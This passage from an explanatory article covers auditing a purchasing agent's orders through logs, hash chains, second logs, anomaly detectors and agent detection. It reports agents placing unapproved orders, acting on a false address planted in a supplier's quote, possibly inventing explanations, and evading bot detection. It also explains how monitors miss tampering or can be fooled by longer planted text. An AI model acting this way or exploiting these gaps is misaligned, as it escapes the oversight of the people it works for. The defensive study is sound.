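If the agent shares the planner's login, an order with no approval record could be one she typed herself. The company can ask her, but it would save time to have her confirm her own orders on her phone too, or to give the agent a token that identifies it.

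### What to put in the log

Reconciliation can show that nobody approved 52 bearings, but not why the agent ordered them. An investigator needs a log for that, preferably one in which each part comes from the program best placed to know it:

| Field | Entry for the order of 52 | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Planner | Login server |
| Agent | Reorder-agent, with its version | Login server |
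| Instruction | Her message, as request 318 | Chat software |
| Sources read | Stock record and supplier's quote, with a copy or hash of each | The program that fetches them |
| Action | Supplier, item, quantity, price and address | Monitor |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the version of the policy | Monitor |
| Approval | None for 52 | Approval app |
| Result | Supplier's confirmation number | Executor |

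In the case of the false address, an investigator could use the list of sources to search the documents and find that the address appeared only in the supplier's quote. The company should keep a copy of the quote, because a hash can confirm that a document matches the original but can't recover its text.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), an Internet-Draft that an IETF working group has since adopted, sets a shorter minimum for what a log should record. It includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects related entries. Zhao points out that it leaves out the details of the action, such as an email's recipient. A log that meets the minimum could therefore contain the same entry for an order of 40 bearings as for an order of 52.

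Booth and colleagues asked industry how agents could reliably log their intent as well as their actions. An agent's explanation can help an investigator decide where to look, but the agent may have made it up, so the instruction it received and the documents it read are better evidence.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. Whether a purchasing agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. According to Zhao, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

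Detailed logs can reveal personal information and secrets. Kasselman and colleagues advise logging an identifier or hash of an access token, never the token itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, erases the encrypted contents of old log entries, including the planner's messages, but keeps the entries' hashes and the authorisation decisions so that an auditor can still check that the sequence is intact.

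### What a hash chain can prove

A log is poor evidence if someone can quietly edit it after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

```
h1 = hash(start, 1, "planner asks for 40 bearings")
h2 = hash(h1,    2, "agent orders 52 bearings")
h3 = hash(h2,    3, "supplier confirms 52 bearings")
```

If someone changes 52 to 40 in the second entry, its hash no longer matches `h2`. If they also replace `h2`, `h3` no longer matches. Deleting or reordering entries also breaks the chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

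Anyone who controls the whole log can change the second entry and recompute every later hash. To expose this, the company can regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, who can later compare it with the log. The company can also compute the hashes with a secret key, as macaroons do. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a log of this kind against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts. The attackers did not have the key, so the result confirms that the method works as designed, but the method does not protect against an administrator who has the key.

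A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the agent's software records an order for 40 bearings when the agent ordered 52, the chain will show only that nobody has altered the entry since.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a programming agent's harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log, leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28. Logs can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, which left gaps in 19 of 28 runs.

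Carefully reading a log is a poor substitute for checking it against independent evidence. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. Panels of three people identified 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the originals. One language model identified 49 per cent and wrongly suspected 5 per cent.

A second log worked much better. The researchers recorded the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, then compared the two logs in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These were programming tasks, but a similar check is possible in purchasing, where the executor or the supplier can provide the second record. An entry of "40" in one log and "52" in the other would expose the false entry. The two logs would match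 if the agent accurately recorded an order that nobody approved, so the company would still need the approval records.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A company would therefore probably have to set up the second log itself.

### Why most alarms are false

Some orders have no exact terms to compare with. If the planner has told the agent to "keep Plant 2 supplied", reconciliation cannot show whether 52 bearings are too many. The company can instead use anomaly detection, in which software learns what ordinary orders look like and flags unusual ones. It might flag a new address or a quantity far above normal.

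The difficulty is that unapproved orders are probably rare. Suppose a company sends 100,000 orders a year, of which 20 are unapproved. A detector catches 95 per cent of the unapproved orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| | Orders | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | 20 | 19 |
| Approved | 99,980 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,019 |

Only 19 of the 1,019 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are correct. Checking all of them at five minutes each would take about 85 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in every 5,300 approved orders.

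Published accuracy figures can make this hard to see because researchers often test detectors on data with many bad cases. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model monitor that caught 95.4 per cent of misbehaving agents and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the others. In its test set, 8.1 per cent of cases were bad, so about 60 per cent of alarms were right. At the same error rates, the company with 20 unapproved orders would get 19 true alarms and about 5,600 false ones, so only 0.3 per cent of its alarms would be right. Even real purchasing data may have a much higher share of bad cases than this company does. In one set of 251,734 purchase records in *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), 3.8 per cent are labelled as risky, 190 times the share of unapproved orders in this example.

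Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' activity logs. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases. The researchers then calculated how detectors would perform if only 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. One of their own detectors ranked an attacked session above a normal one 88 per cent of the time, but at that attack rate it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one.

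Their detectors, when trained on one set of tasks, also did no better than chance on a second. One detector had learned to associate short documents with attacks, so adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks it caught from 77 to 3 per cent. A supplier who planted a false address could easily make the quote longer. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action fits the user's request, worked on the second set of tasks without special training. But with an open model, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would have been right at a 2 per cent attack rate.

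A company can limit the work by checking only the highest-scoring orders, but those may all have the same kind of problem. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of anomaly in four real companies' accounts. In the largest set, with about 280,000 entries, an average of about 98 of the top 100 entries flagged by three detectors were anomalies, and at least 95.8 of those were entries in accounts that nobody had used before. An auditor checking those 100 would have seen almost none of the other four kinds. In purchasing, a similar list might be full of orders from new suppliers and contain no duplicate orders.

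Retraining a detector on reviewers' answers can help it find many more anomalies but few additional kinds. On a public set of artificial accounts with eight kinds of anomaly, retraining raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that false alarms also make people less willing to respond to later alarms. It therefore makes sense to reconcile all orders first, then use anomaly scores only to rank those whose approved terms are vague. Reconciliation can produce false alarms too. If the approval app lost one approval in a thousand, the query would list about 100 approved orders alongside the 20 unapproved ones. The company could prevent these false alarms by fixing the app, but anomaly scores could still flag legitimate orders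 that happen to be unusual.

### Recognising an agent in a person's session

If the agent works through the planner's browser, the purchasing system may be able to recognise it from its behaviour. An agent may pause while the language model works, then quickly take several actions. It may click without first moving the mouse, or read a long page without scrolling. The system can also examine the browser's settings and how the browser sets up its network connection.

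It is hard to tell how well detectors can identify AI agents outside a laboratory. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, which lets software control it. Three detectors trained only to distinguish humans from traditional bots misclassified 30 to 39 per cent of the agents as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors found every agent in the test, even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

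The detectors recognised Playwright, not the language model's reasoning. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse and scroll wheel do. An agent that controlled the computer in another way might not be detectable by this method. Some of the measured difference may also come from the tasks, because the people were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, whereas the agents filled in forms and read pages. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether agents behave recognisably differently from both humans and ordinary bots.

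Some agents are designed to avoid being recognized as bots. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined six popular web agents and found stealth features in all the open-source ones. Two of them are advertised as able to get past bot detection.

Recording these signals raises a privacy objection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that typing rhythm, mouse movements and browsing habits can distinguish individual users, so a company that records them to find out whether the planner is using an agent also collects a behavioural profile of her. It should at least tell her, keep the data only briefly and not use it to measure her work.

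The detector could mistake employees who use a keyboard, screen reader or voice control instead of a mouse for agents, because they may produce few of the movements it uses to identify humans. The human data in Choudhary and colleagues' study came only from mouse users, so their accuracy figures don't show how often this would happen. Blocking every suspected agent could prevent disabled employees from doing their work.

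An order that appears to come from an agent isn't necessarily unapproved, since the planner may have asked the agent to buy the bearings. The purchasing system should ask her to confirm the order on her phone, in a way that works with her assistive technology. If she confirms it, the system doesn't need to determine whether she or an agent entered it.

### Before dispatch or at month end

The company can run the reconciliation query before it sends an order, after the supplier replies, or when it closes its accounts for the month. Later checks have more records to compare but leave fewer ways to undo a mistake:

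| When | Records available | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before dispatch | Order and approval | Refuse to send the order |
| When the supplier confirms | The supplier's copy as well | Cancel, if the cancellation window is open |
| At month end | Deliveries, invoices and payments as well | Return goods, dispute invoices, repair the fault |

If the agent repeats the order for 40 bearings every weekday from 7 October 2026 and its budget covers every order, the company will have sent 18 orders worth €68,400 by the month-end check on 31 October. The planner will have approved only one of them. A check before dispatch would stop the second order on 8 October.

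The check before dispatch covers only orders that reach the executor. If the agent emails the supplier directly to order 80 bearings, the company may first learn of the order from the supplier's confirmation or invoice. If it checks confirmations daily, it might find the order in time to cancel it. If it waits until month end, it may already have paid.

False alarms also do more harm before dispatch, because each one delays an order. The company can reasonably hold every order whose quantity or address differs from the approved terms, since few legitimate orders should differ. But holding 1,000 orders a year because they looked unusual would delay many parts that somebody needed. It is more reasonable to review most of those orders after dispatch, though the company might still hold an unusual order that was very large or impossible to cancel.

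At month end, the company can also test whether the earlier checks worked. If it finds an order for 52 bearings under an approval for 40, either the executor's check failed or the agent found a way around it. Zhao suggests testing reconciliation itself by planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting some entries to see whether the auditor correctly answers "cannot tell". Zhao has not yet run that test, but a company could run it on a copy of last month's orders.
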